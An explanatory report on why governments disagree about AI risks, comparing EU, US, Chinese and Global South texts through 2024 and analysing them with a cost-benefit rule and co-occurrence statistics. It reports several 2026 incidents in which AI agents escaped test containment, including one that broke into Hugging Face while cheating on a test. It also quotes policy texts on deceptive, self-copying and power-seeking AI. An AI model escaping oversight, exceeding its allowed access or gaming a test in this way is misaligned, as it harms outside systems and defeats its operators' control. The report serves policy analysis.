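# Why governments disagree about which AI risks are real, and whether evidence can change their minds

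## What it means for a government to treat an AI risk as real

Governments state their views on the dangers of artificial intelligence in laws, orders, strategies, technical standards and leaders' speeches. Countries differ in which dangers they list and how urgently they describe each one. One danger is that an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, could leave the closed environment where its developer is testing it and start to act on outside systems. In July 2026, an agent built on models from the American company OpenAI did this and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models.

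China's president, Xi Jinping, said in a general speech that month that AI should "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). The White House was "monitoring" what Revell described as a cybersecurity incident (*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, 2026). European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said of another OpenAI case that it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost" (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). India's November 2025 AI governance guidelines emphasize deepfakes, bias and access to computing power.

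A government's official risk perception consists of the dangers its authoritative texts present as worth acting on. Its officials may privately believe something else or disagree among themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* describes how members of both American parties criticized the administration's limited response. This report therefore uses "Washington" and "Beijing" as shorthand for whoever issued the text in question.

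### Three families of risk and the evidence for each

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop or correct. There is no record of past catastrophes, so the evidence consists of incidents and evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sealed-off environment in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing it. UK AISI is the British government's tester of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at their time. A result like this is evidence of what a model can do, but it doesn't show how often the model would try the same thing in ordinary use or whether its operators could have stopped it.

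People also disagree about what an incident is evidence of. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" for OpenAI's agent. In his view, it had a task, carried it out, and cheated on the way. Woodward is probably right about motive, but loss of control does not require malice. OpenAI's researchers did not intend the agent to enter another company's systems, but it did so to get a good score on a cybersecurity test.

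Misuse means people using AI on purpose to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, weapons making or fraud. Evidence about this risk includes police files, companies' reports of accounts they have banned, experiments that compare what people achieve with and without a model's help, and tests of what a model can do. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told several departments to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A high score on a capability test shows what an attacker could do with the model, but it is weak evidence of how many attackers will try.

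Ethical harms are harms to rights, fairness, privacy, dignity or culture from AI in ordinary use. They happen often enough to be measured statistically, through error rates for different groups of people, complaints to regulators, audits and court rulings. Governments argue over whether a face-recognition system's errors, or the surveillance itself, are a harm that the state should prevent, but seldom over whether the system misidentifies people.

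The same capability can pose more than one kind of risk. A model that is good at breaking into computers is a misuse risk if a criminal uses it and a control risk if it acts without being told to. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, treated this capability as a foreign threat, writing that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Xi had spoken about human control two months earlier.

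### How much weight an official text carries

Putting a warning in a binding law is a different act from printing it in a magazine, so the ranking below sorts official texts by whom they bind.

| Effect of the text | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds companies | Regulations such as the AI Act | Acts of Congress and the rules agencies issue under them | Laws, State Council regulations, ministry rules, mandatory standards |
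| Binds or steers officials | Commission guidelines on how it will apply a law | Executive orders | Party decisions, speeches by Xi Jinping |
| Offers companies something to follow | Harmonised standards, codes of practice | Voluntary frameworks | Recommended standards, AI Safety Governance Frameworks |
| Signals an opinion | Spokespeople's remarks | The president's remarks to reporters | Articles in the Party's theory journal |

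The European Union relies mainly on binding law, the top row of the table. The AI Act applies directly in every member state. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is considering investigations over escaped agents, which could bring fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), and some argue that its research exemption applies to a company's internal tests.

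An American executive order directs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. The June 2026 order gave departments 60 days to set up their benchmarking and decide the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary for companies, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the text rules out mandatory licensing. The administration finished the resulting framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order is therefore good evidence that the president's staff worry about cyberattacks, but it provides little evidence that any company must behave differently.

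China has a legal hierarchy and a Communist Party hierarchy. In the legal hierarchy, statutes rank above State Council regulations, which rank above the rules of ministries and of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which are guidance. A general AI law would rank at the top, but in August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, was still describing research into broader legislation. In the Party hierarchy, officials at every level take direction from Xi's speeches, which have no legal rank.

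*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, ranks lower on that ladder. In November 2026 it published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan's judgement that no outlet as authoritative had used stronger language on the subject. The post also notes that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The essay is best read as a sign of what senior people now permit others to say.

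Many developing countries address AI risks mainly through strategy documents. The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy, for instance, does not bind its member states, so a country's budget lines or procurement rules can be better evidence of its priorities.

### One word, different objects

Even texts of equal weight are hard to compare, because the same words mean different things in different texts. "Safety" in European law comes from the regulation of products such as machinery and medical devices, where it means the product does not injure anyone. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who writes about AI *anquan* may mean a reliable model, a protected network, a stable society or all of these.

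Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences. They gathered official texts that the EU, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025, among them the AI Act, President Biden's executive order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program then moved a window of 15 terms along each set of texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. For any two terms x and y they computed the normalised pointwise mutual information:

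NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ (−log₂ P(x, y))

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they never appear apart. Guo and Zhang also computed each term's eigenvector centrality, which is high when a term is linked to other well-connected terms. They took high centrality as a sign of where the practical mechanisms of regulation lie.

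| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms closest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |
| Terms with the highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment, finance | generated content, labelling |
| Appearances of "safety" or *anquan* | 154 | 26 | 196 |

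Guo and Zhang conclude from these patterns that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this difference "structural incommensurability". They argue that international coordination fails because the parties are not governing the same thing, and that technical adjustments alone cannot fix this.

The counts behind the scores support this unevenly. In the European texts, "health" falls in 975 windows, and "safety" is in 715 of those, partly because the AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". That association is solid, and the phrase does come from product law. In the American texts, "robustness" falls in just 15 windows. A window of 15 terms that moves one term at a time passes over every word 15 times, so 15 windows amount to a single appearance. The same is true of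 "reliability". The American result therefore rests on very little text, and the texts include an order Trump revoked in January 2025. The Chinese link between *anquan* and "stability" has better but still thin support, from about nine appearances of "stability". Guo and Zhang also study only the three largest powers, so their results do not extend to India, Brazil or Kenya.

Their Chinese figures give some reason for optimism, because the second-closest term to *anquan* is "evaluation". Biden's order, as published on GovInfo, also tied safe and secure AI to "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". If both governments closely associate testing with safety, a shared evaluation, meaning a test that they run together or whose method and data each can check, could give them common evidence on at least some questions.

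Vocabulary can also change by decree. Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The word "AI" should appear far less often in American documents after that date, without any change in what officials fear.

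### Four causes of disagreement

Two governments that mean the same thing by an escaping agent may still disagree about how probable it is. In September 2026, Trump responded to calls to slow AI development by telling reporters that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). China's 2024 framework states that nobody can rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. That wording is compatible with a very small probability, and neither side gave a number, so the two positions are not necessarily as opposed as they sound. Tests and incidents bear most directly on disagreements about probability.

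Differences in values are another cause of disagreement. One government may consider a loss of privacy grave and a period of public disorder tolerable, while its neighbour ranks them the other way round. Governments also differ in how much weight they give to foreigners or to people not yet born. Two governments can therefore accept the same laboratory result about what a model does and still disagree about how bad that is.

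Governments also differ in what they stand to gain or lose from restricting AI. In the same conversation, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. That is a claim about what the US would lose by being cautious, and a person could accept it while thinking loss of control quite likely. A country with no frontier developers gives up little when the training of large models is restricted, though it may lose a great deal if the restriction cuts off its access to them.

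Governments make some statements for strategic effect, and these are the hardest to recognise. A government can stress a danger to slow a rival or win allies, and can deny one to protect its industry. Chen's warning about American models appeared while Chinese developers were promoting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as better for cyber defence. The warning helps them promote those models whether or not Chen believes it. The view a government sincerely holds is often also the one that benefits it, and the wording of a statement rarely shows which motive was behind it.

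Guo and Zhang reject rivalry as an explanation because, they argue, the powers are not governing a single asset and so are not competing over one. But Trump gave competition with China as his reason for holding back, which counts against their argument.

### When a government should act

A simple rule from cost-benefit analysis helps to keep these causes apart. A government should act if

p × L × r > C

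where p is the probability of the harm over some period, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that the proposed measure would remove, and C the cost of the measure, including growth or strategic advantage forgone. Beliefs about probability enter through p and values mostly through L. Strategic statements stand outside the rule, because they need not report anyone's real estimate of any term in it.

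Suppose two governments agree that a serious loss-of-control event has a 2% chance of happening in the next ten years and would cost $5 trillion. Government A hosts several frontier developers. Its proposed testing law would remove 30% of the risk and cost $20 billion. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $5 trillion × 0.3 = $30 billion, which exceeds the cost, so A acts. Government B hosts no such developers, and a similar law there would remove only 5% of the risk at a cost of $10 billion. The expected benefit is only $5 billion, so B does nothing. An observer who saw only the two decisions might conclude that B does not believe in the danger, even though both governments estimate the same risk.

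Each government would change its mind at a probability equal to the cost divided by L × r, which is about 1.3% for A and 4% for B. If a shared evaluation now convinces both that the probability is 5%, B's expected benefit rises to $12.5 billion and B acts too. But suppose A also comes to fear that a rival will overtake it while its own companies wait for test results, and puts the cost at $80 billion. Its threshold rises to 5.3%, and A drops the law despite the more alarming evidence. How far a result should move p depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the danger is real than if it is not.

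The values of r and C also depend on what other governments do. If A and its rival both adopt the same law at the same time, A no longer fears falling behind, and the law removes more of the risk. This may partly explain why Trump, who had dismissed the warnings in September, said after meeting Xi in November that the two would do "some joint guardrails". He could have said this without changing his view of the probability. The phrase may also have been mostly for show, and jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

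No cabinet does this calculation, and the rule is more useful for showing where a disagreement lies than for settling it. It also has a known weakness with extreme losses. If L is human extinction, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any cost, and people who distrust that conclusion tend to distrust the multiplication too.

### Signs that evidence moved a government

Four signs help to judge whether a test result or other finding changed an official position:

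1. An official text cites the result.
2. The wording of official texts changed after the result.
3. A legal duty or public money followed.
4. The change held when keeping it became costly.

The fourth is the most demanding, and it best exposes statements made for effect, since a government that was only posturing would have little reason to give anything up for its position. The first is the easiest to check where test results are public, but in the United States they often are not. The cyber benchmarks are classified, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). American officials could be responding to results that no public document mentions, so a missing citation is weaker evidence of indifference in Washington than in Brussels.

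A government measure that follows an incident may not be a response to it. The Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but legislators had fixed that date in 2024. The White House finished its testing framework the same month because the order of 2 June had set a 60-day deadline. Chinese regulators had named "operational loss of control" as a security risk in their guidelines for AI agents in May, two months before the break-in.

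## 2016 to 2024: from ethics principles to catastrophic risks

From 2016 to 2022, most governments wrote about AI as an industry they wanted to build, with side effects on jobs, privacy and fairness that they would have to manage. A few of their texts mentioned loss of control, usually in a single sentence. In November 2023, the United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries agreed that the most advanced models could cause "catastrophic" harm. In the meantime, the models had become much more capable and prominent researchers had begun to warn about them in public, but no AI catastrophe had happened.

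### An industry to build

China's planners saw AI mainly as a source of growth. In May 2016 the government issued a three-year plan to find "new momentum for economic development" in AI (*"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated in 2022 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set much larger goals. It wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, compared with a target of 150 billion yuan for 2020.

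DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that only a small part of the 2017 plan concerns danger. The State Council expected AI to disrupt employment, law, privacy and international relations. It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It also wanted AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable", and named "robot alienation" as a problem that countries should study together. The Council didn't define that phrase, which may refer to robots turning against their makers.

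The Council wrote that AI could help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so keep society stable. It counted this use of AI as a benefit, though European and American officials would later list it as a harm.

In 2016, President Obama's science advisers considered whether superintelligent machines might escape human control, and concluded that the subject should have little influence on current policy. They thought that general AI, a system that matches people across all mental tasks, was at least decades away. They also argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified, namely address existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund longer-term research. Officials rarely commit themselves on timing like this, and faster progress could overturn the advisers' position.

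President Trump's first administration worried more about losing America's lead. His order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (February 2019) told agencies to reduce barriers to the use of AI and to keep American technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It also told them to protect civil liberties and privacy, but it does not mention loss of control.

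Russell Vought, the White House budget director, then issued *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) to agencies. It covered only "narrow" AI, which performs specific tasks, and not more general systems. Vought told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. They should compare the risks of an AI system with those of whatever it would replace, and presumably permit the system if its risks were lower. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the guidance reasoned and its scope reasonable, but expressed concern about its long-term effect on regulation.

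India's planners were more concerned with catching up. In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a national strategy that concentrated on healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. NITI Aayog hoped that Indian companies would develop products in these sectors that other developing countries could use. The obstacles listed in the strategy were mostly shortages of trained researchers, usable data and affordable computing. Its ethics chapter covered biased data, decisions that nobody can explain, and privacy.

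### Ethics principles

European officials began with ethics and moved on to law. In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements that include human oversight, privacy, transparency and fairness. The experts also mentioned longer-term concerns, possibly including superintelligence, though they noted that many people considered it unrealistic. They still recommended regular reviews, because the harm could be very large and nobody knew how the technology would develop. The cost-benefit rule in the previous section supports this reasoning.

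The Commission left superintelligence out of the AI Act it proposed in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by use, proposing to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to impose duties on others, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so it had no clear place in this scheme. The proposal also required that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

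UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021 with the agreement of all 193 member states. The United States had left the agency by then. The members opposed using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and wrote that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to machines. The recommendation is not binding, so a government gives up little by agreeing to it. China agreed four years after its cabinet had praised AI for tracking the public mood.

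China wrote its own principles in the same years. A national expert committee published eight of them in June 2019, on subjects such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. The last one, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), includes a call to "anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". In September 2021 the committee issued more detailed norms, with 18 specific requirements. The South China Morning Post quoted Rebecca Arcesati, of the German think tank MERICS, calling them the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the committee named no penalties or means of enforcement.

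The 2021 norms include the sentence "Ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi used almost the same words in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, so the wording alone is poor evidence that the incident changed anyone's mind. The sentence also had a milder meaning in 2021. The committee placed it after users' rights to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and shut a system down, all of which concern a person's control over a product.

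In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned to civil rights under President Biden. Its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) set out five protections: safe and effective systems, no discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. These were guidance, and they applied to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, however simple the technology. OSTP did not discuss AI that resists its operators.

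Vought and OSTP agreed on more facts than their conclusions suggest. Both wrote that algorithms can discriminate. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly reject 8% of creditworthy applicants from a minority group, and an AI system would wrongly reject 5%. By Vought's comparison, the system is an improvement, and a regulator should hesitate to block it. OSTP started from the principle that nobody should face discrimination by an algorithm, so the 5% is still a wrong that the bank has to look for and correct. Measuring the error rates more accurately would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

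The table below lists how close each of these texts comes to loss of control.

| Text | Main concerns | Closest mention of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Report by Obama's science advisers, 2016 | Jobs, fairness, safety | Superintelligent machines beyond human control, as a speculative long-term risk |
| China's development plan, 2017 | Growth, jobs, social ethics | "Robot alienation", undefined |
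| India's strategy, 2018 | Scarce skills, data and computing | No listed risk |
| US order and guidance, 2019 and 2020 | Losing the lead, excessive regulation | None, and the guidance covers only narrow AI |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Rights, fairness, transparency | Long-term concerns that deserve regular review |
| China's governance principles, 2019 | Fairness, privacy, responsibility | Future risks from more advanced AI |
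| EU's AI Act proposal, 2021 | Product safety, fundamental rights | A stop button for high-risk systems |
| UNESCO's Recommendation, 2021 | Dignity, rights, culture | People keep life-and-death decisions |
| China's ethical norms, 2021 | Fairness, privacy | AI "always under human control" |
| US Blueprint, 2022 | Civil rights, privacy | A human alternative and fallback |

The 2021 and 2022 entries all assume that the system will follow instructions. A stop button or a right to opt out helps when a person has lost track of such a system. In this report, loss of control also includes cases where the operators press the button and the system has already found a way around it. Of the groups in the table, Obama's advisers raised that possibility most clearly, when they described machines that people could no longer understand or control. The European experts came close when they mentioned superintelligence,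 but neither group treated the danger as pressing.

### Three weeks in autumn 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined several hundred researchers and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was expert opinion and reported no new test results. Between 18 October and 2 November, the Chinese and US governments and the countries at a summit in Britain all issued texts on AI's dangers.

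Xi went first, announcing the Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum, China's meeting with countries that take part in its infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and asks countries to give development and security equal weight. It also calls on developers to keep AI under human control and on governments to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing it.

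Much of the Initiative is about who may have the technology. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a note from an association of privacy professionals, quotes the Initiative's demand for "equal rights" to develop AI and its opposition to "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The United States had tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China the day before Xi spoke. Xi's staff must have drafted the text earlier, but the first chip controls were already a year old.

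China Daily reported that a Chinese spokesperson also called for aid to developing countries and for talks on a UN institution to govern AI. Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the UN asked for the Initiative to be sent to every member state as a General Assembly document, in the letter that opens United Nations' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Because China was seeking support against the chip controls as well as describing dangers, the Initiative is better evidence of what Beijing wanted from other countries than of what it feared from AI.

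Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers the same day. On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both China and the United States, as well as Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

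The best-known sentence of the Declaration begins "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories said this harm could come from "intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what its makers wanted. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI that amplifies disinformation.

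The Declaration kept the older concerns prominent. Before turning to frontier models, the signatories listed human rights, fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content, and called all of these issues "critically important". They also welcomed help for developing countries that want to build their own AI capacity. A government that cared mainly about discrimination or access could therefore sign without changing its priorities.

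The wording about catastrophe was also easy to accept, because it included no probability. The signatories accepted no legal duties and noted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. They did agree to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report. Many of them had agreed that a danger was possible before anyone had a good way to measure it.

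Some governments became more specific about the risks at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024). The ministers described models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the ministers' statement, but China did not.

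### Definitions and computing thresholds

Biden's order put extreme risks into a legal definition. The version that the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) opens with fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and threats to national security. Loss of control appears later, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large general-purpose model that does well, or could easily be made to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples:

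1. The model makes it much easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically.
3. It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Biden used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report to the government when they trained a model that met the definition, and to include the results of their safety tests. He provisionally set the reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

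European negotiators settled on a similar method when they agreed on the final AI Act in December 2023. The Act became law in 2024 and has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

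A common estimate of the computing that a language model needs in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes about two operations per token to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model afterwards. Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The same model was therefore above the European threshold and below the American one.

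This does not show that Brussels thought catastrophe more likely than Washington did. Computing power is a convenient proxy for danger because a company knows how much it will use before training starts, but it only measures the size of the training run. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power.

The European duties are stronger than those in Biden's executive order, which required reports and which Trump revoked in January 2025. Under the AI Act, a developer above the threshold must test its model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. But lawmakers added these rules on catastrophic risk to a law about products and rights, and most of the Act still follows the 2021 proposal, which banned some uses and set duties for employers, banks and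 the police.

### China's Framework 1.0 and the spread of wording

The highest-ranking Chinese texts of this period contained little about loss of control. The binding rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 deal mostly with content. They forbid companies to offer services that produce material against state power or national unity, and also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system of oversight to keep AI safe, in one clause of a long decision on reform.

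TC260, the standards committee, supplied the detail in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), published on 9 September, which put Xi's Initiative into practice. Gao Lin, an official of the Cyberspace Administration, had suggested in November 2023 that standards writers take the Initiative as their guide, according to SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European bodies. The framework came out less than a year after Xi's speech, which is quick for standards work.

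The committee described 26 risks. Half, such as biased data, unexplained outputs and stolen models, come from the technology itself. The other half come from its use and include cyberattacks, weapons, crime and "cognitive warfare", the use of fake content and automated accounts to influence what a population believes. The technical risks also include the "unilateral coercive measures" of "certain countries", which could cut off supplies of chips and software. No Western text in this section treats American export controls as an AI safety risk.

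The last of the 26 risks is that AI becomes uncontrollable. A system acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, starts "seeking for external power" and tries to take control from humans. The committee listed this under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. The scenario is more drastic than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but a researcher who counted headings could easily conclude that China cared about ethics and not about loss of control.

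The committee's remedies suggest that it had thought less about uncontrollable AI than about misuse. To keep AI from helping with weapons, it advised developers to remove sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training sets, and to track who uses their systems and for what. For uncontrollable AI, it recommended good emergency controls for systems in government, critical infrastructure and public safety. It also recommended regular safety tests, but none specifically for self-copying or deception.

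TC260's passage on weapons and cyberattacks closely resembles Biden's order. Both texts refer to "non-experts" who could "design, synthesize, acquire" and use weapons, with the verbs in the same order. Both then describe the automatic discovery and exploitation of weaknesses against "a wide range of potential targets". TC260's drafters very probably consulted the American text. European lawmakers also borrowed wording. The AI Act's introduction repeats Bletchley's phrase "unintended issues of control", and its mention of models that copy themselves or train other models matches the G7's code of conduct.

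Governments that borrow each other's wording at least have a common list of risks to discuss, but the shared wording is weak evidence that they share a belief. A committee that wants a complete list will include another government's worst case whether or not its own members expect it to happen. No government had cited a test in which a model tried to seize power, so these warnings most likely spread quickly because officials were reading the same experts and one another.

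### The danger of being left out

Only three of Africa's 54 UN member states, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were at Bletchley. The African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from its member states, endorsed the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. The strategy covers the benefits of AI, skills and infrastructure, risks, investment and cooperation. It raises concerns about systems that work badly for Africans because they were shaped by other people's data, about job losses and disinformation, and about damage to African cultures and indigenous knowledge. Much of this reflects a fear that Africans will only consume a technology that others own and control.

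Being left out, unlike the risks in the Bletchley Declaration, is already happening. Under the cost-benefit rule, its probability is close to 1, but how much a country loses is uncertain. Safety measures can also make the problem worse. If a rich country limits exports of chips or models to prevent misuse, it may reduce a small risk for everyone but increase a near-certain loss for a country that has no chips of its own.

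Two large developing countries, India and Brazil, accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley but then budgeted mainly for access to AI. In March 2024 India approved a programme of about 10,370 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion), which included more than 10,000 specialised processors for Indian companies and researchers. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of its seven parts. In July Brazil presented an AI plan worth about 23 billion reais over several years, partly for a supercomputer and for models in Portuguese.

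The UN General Assembly passed two non-binding resolutions on AI that year, both by consensus. The United States led the 21 March resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It treats badly designed or malicious systems as the main danger, because they can violate human rights, spread false information, deepen discrimination and cause accidents. It calls on countries to stop using systems they cannot operate in line with human rights law. It also calls for closing the digital divides between and within countries.

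China led the resolution of 1 July, on international cooperation in building AI capacity. It treats the gap in that capacity between richer and developing countries as the main danger. It calls on richer countries to share knowledge and technology with developing ones, and favours an open business environment that does not discriminate between countries, which was also China's argument against the chip controls. China and the United States supported each other's resolutions. Both texts leave out military AI, and neither names loss of control, although the Bletchley Declaration had raised that risk only months earlier. The drafters had to satisfy some 190 governments, so they kept to the dangers that most of those governments already recognised.

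### The four groups at the end of 2024

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Ethical harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Last of 26 risks in voluntary guidance | Weapons, cyberattacks and "cognitive warfare" in guidance, with binding rules on illegal content | Bias and privacy in norms and binding rules, alongside social order |
| United States | One of three examples in a definition in Biden's order | The main concern about frontier models, with compulsory reports | Civil rights in the order and the Blueprint, but no general AI law |
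| European Union | Named in the introduction to a binding law that makes developers assess systemic risk | Same as for loss of control | The core of the AI Act, with bans and duties |
| Global South | In the Bletchley and Seoul texts that some countries signed, but hardly in their own | Disinformation above all | Bias, jobs, language and culture, alongside the fear of exclusion |

The widest gap over loss of control is between the three large powers and most of the Global South, and differing stakes explain it best. Kenya's government cannot change how a company in California trains a model, so a Kenyan law would remove almost none of the risk. Kenya signed at Bletchley and Seoul, which suggests it does not consider the danger imaginary. None of the three large powers gave a probability for loss of control, so it is impossible to know whether they disagreed about how likely it was.

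The United States, the EU and China all listed weapons and cyberattacks as misuse risks, but China differs in how it treats information. Values best explain this difference. Chinese regulators regard content that challenges the Party's rule as a harm in itself, while American law protects much of the same speech. The complaint about export controls in Framework 1.0 looks more like a strategic statement, since it presents a trade dispute as a safety issue.

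Differences in values also explain most of the disagreement about ethical harms. The EU banned social scoring and restricted police use of face recognition, whereas China's cabinet had welcomed AI that tracks the public mood. Officials on both sides could agree on how well such systems work and still disagree about whether to allow them. The fear of exclusion again comes from what each country has at stake, because a country without chips, data centres or leading companies has the most to lose from being cut off.

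Beliefs about how likely the risks are explain the change over time better than they explain the differences between countries. Obama's advisers set superintelligence aside in 2016 partly because they thought general AI was decades away. By 2023, Biden's staff were writing a definition that included models that deceive their overseers. Some of that change was political, since Biden had different priorities from Trump, whose officials wrote the guidance in between. China's leader did not change in those years, yet its official texts went from an undefined phrase about robots in 2017 to a scenario of machines seeking power in 2024.

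## 2025: official positions move apart

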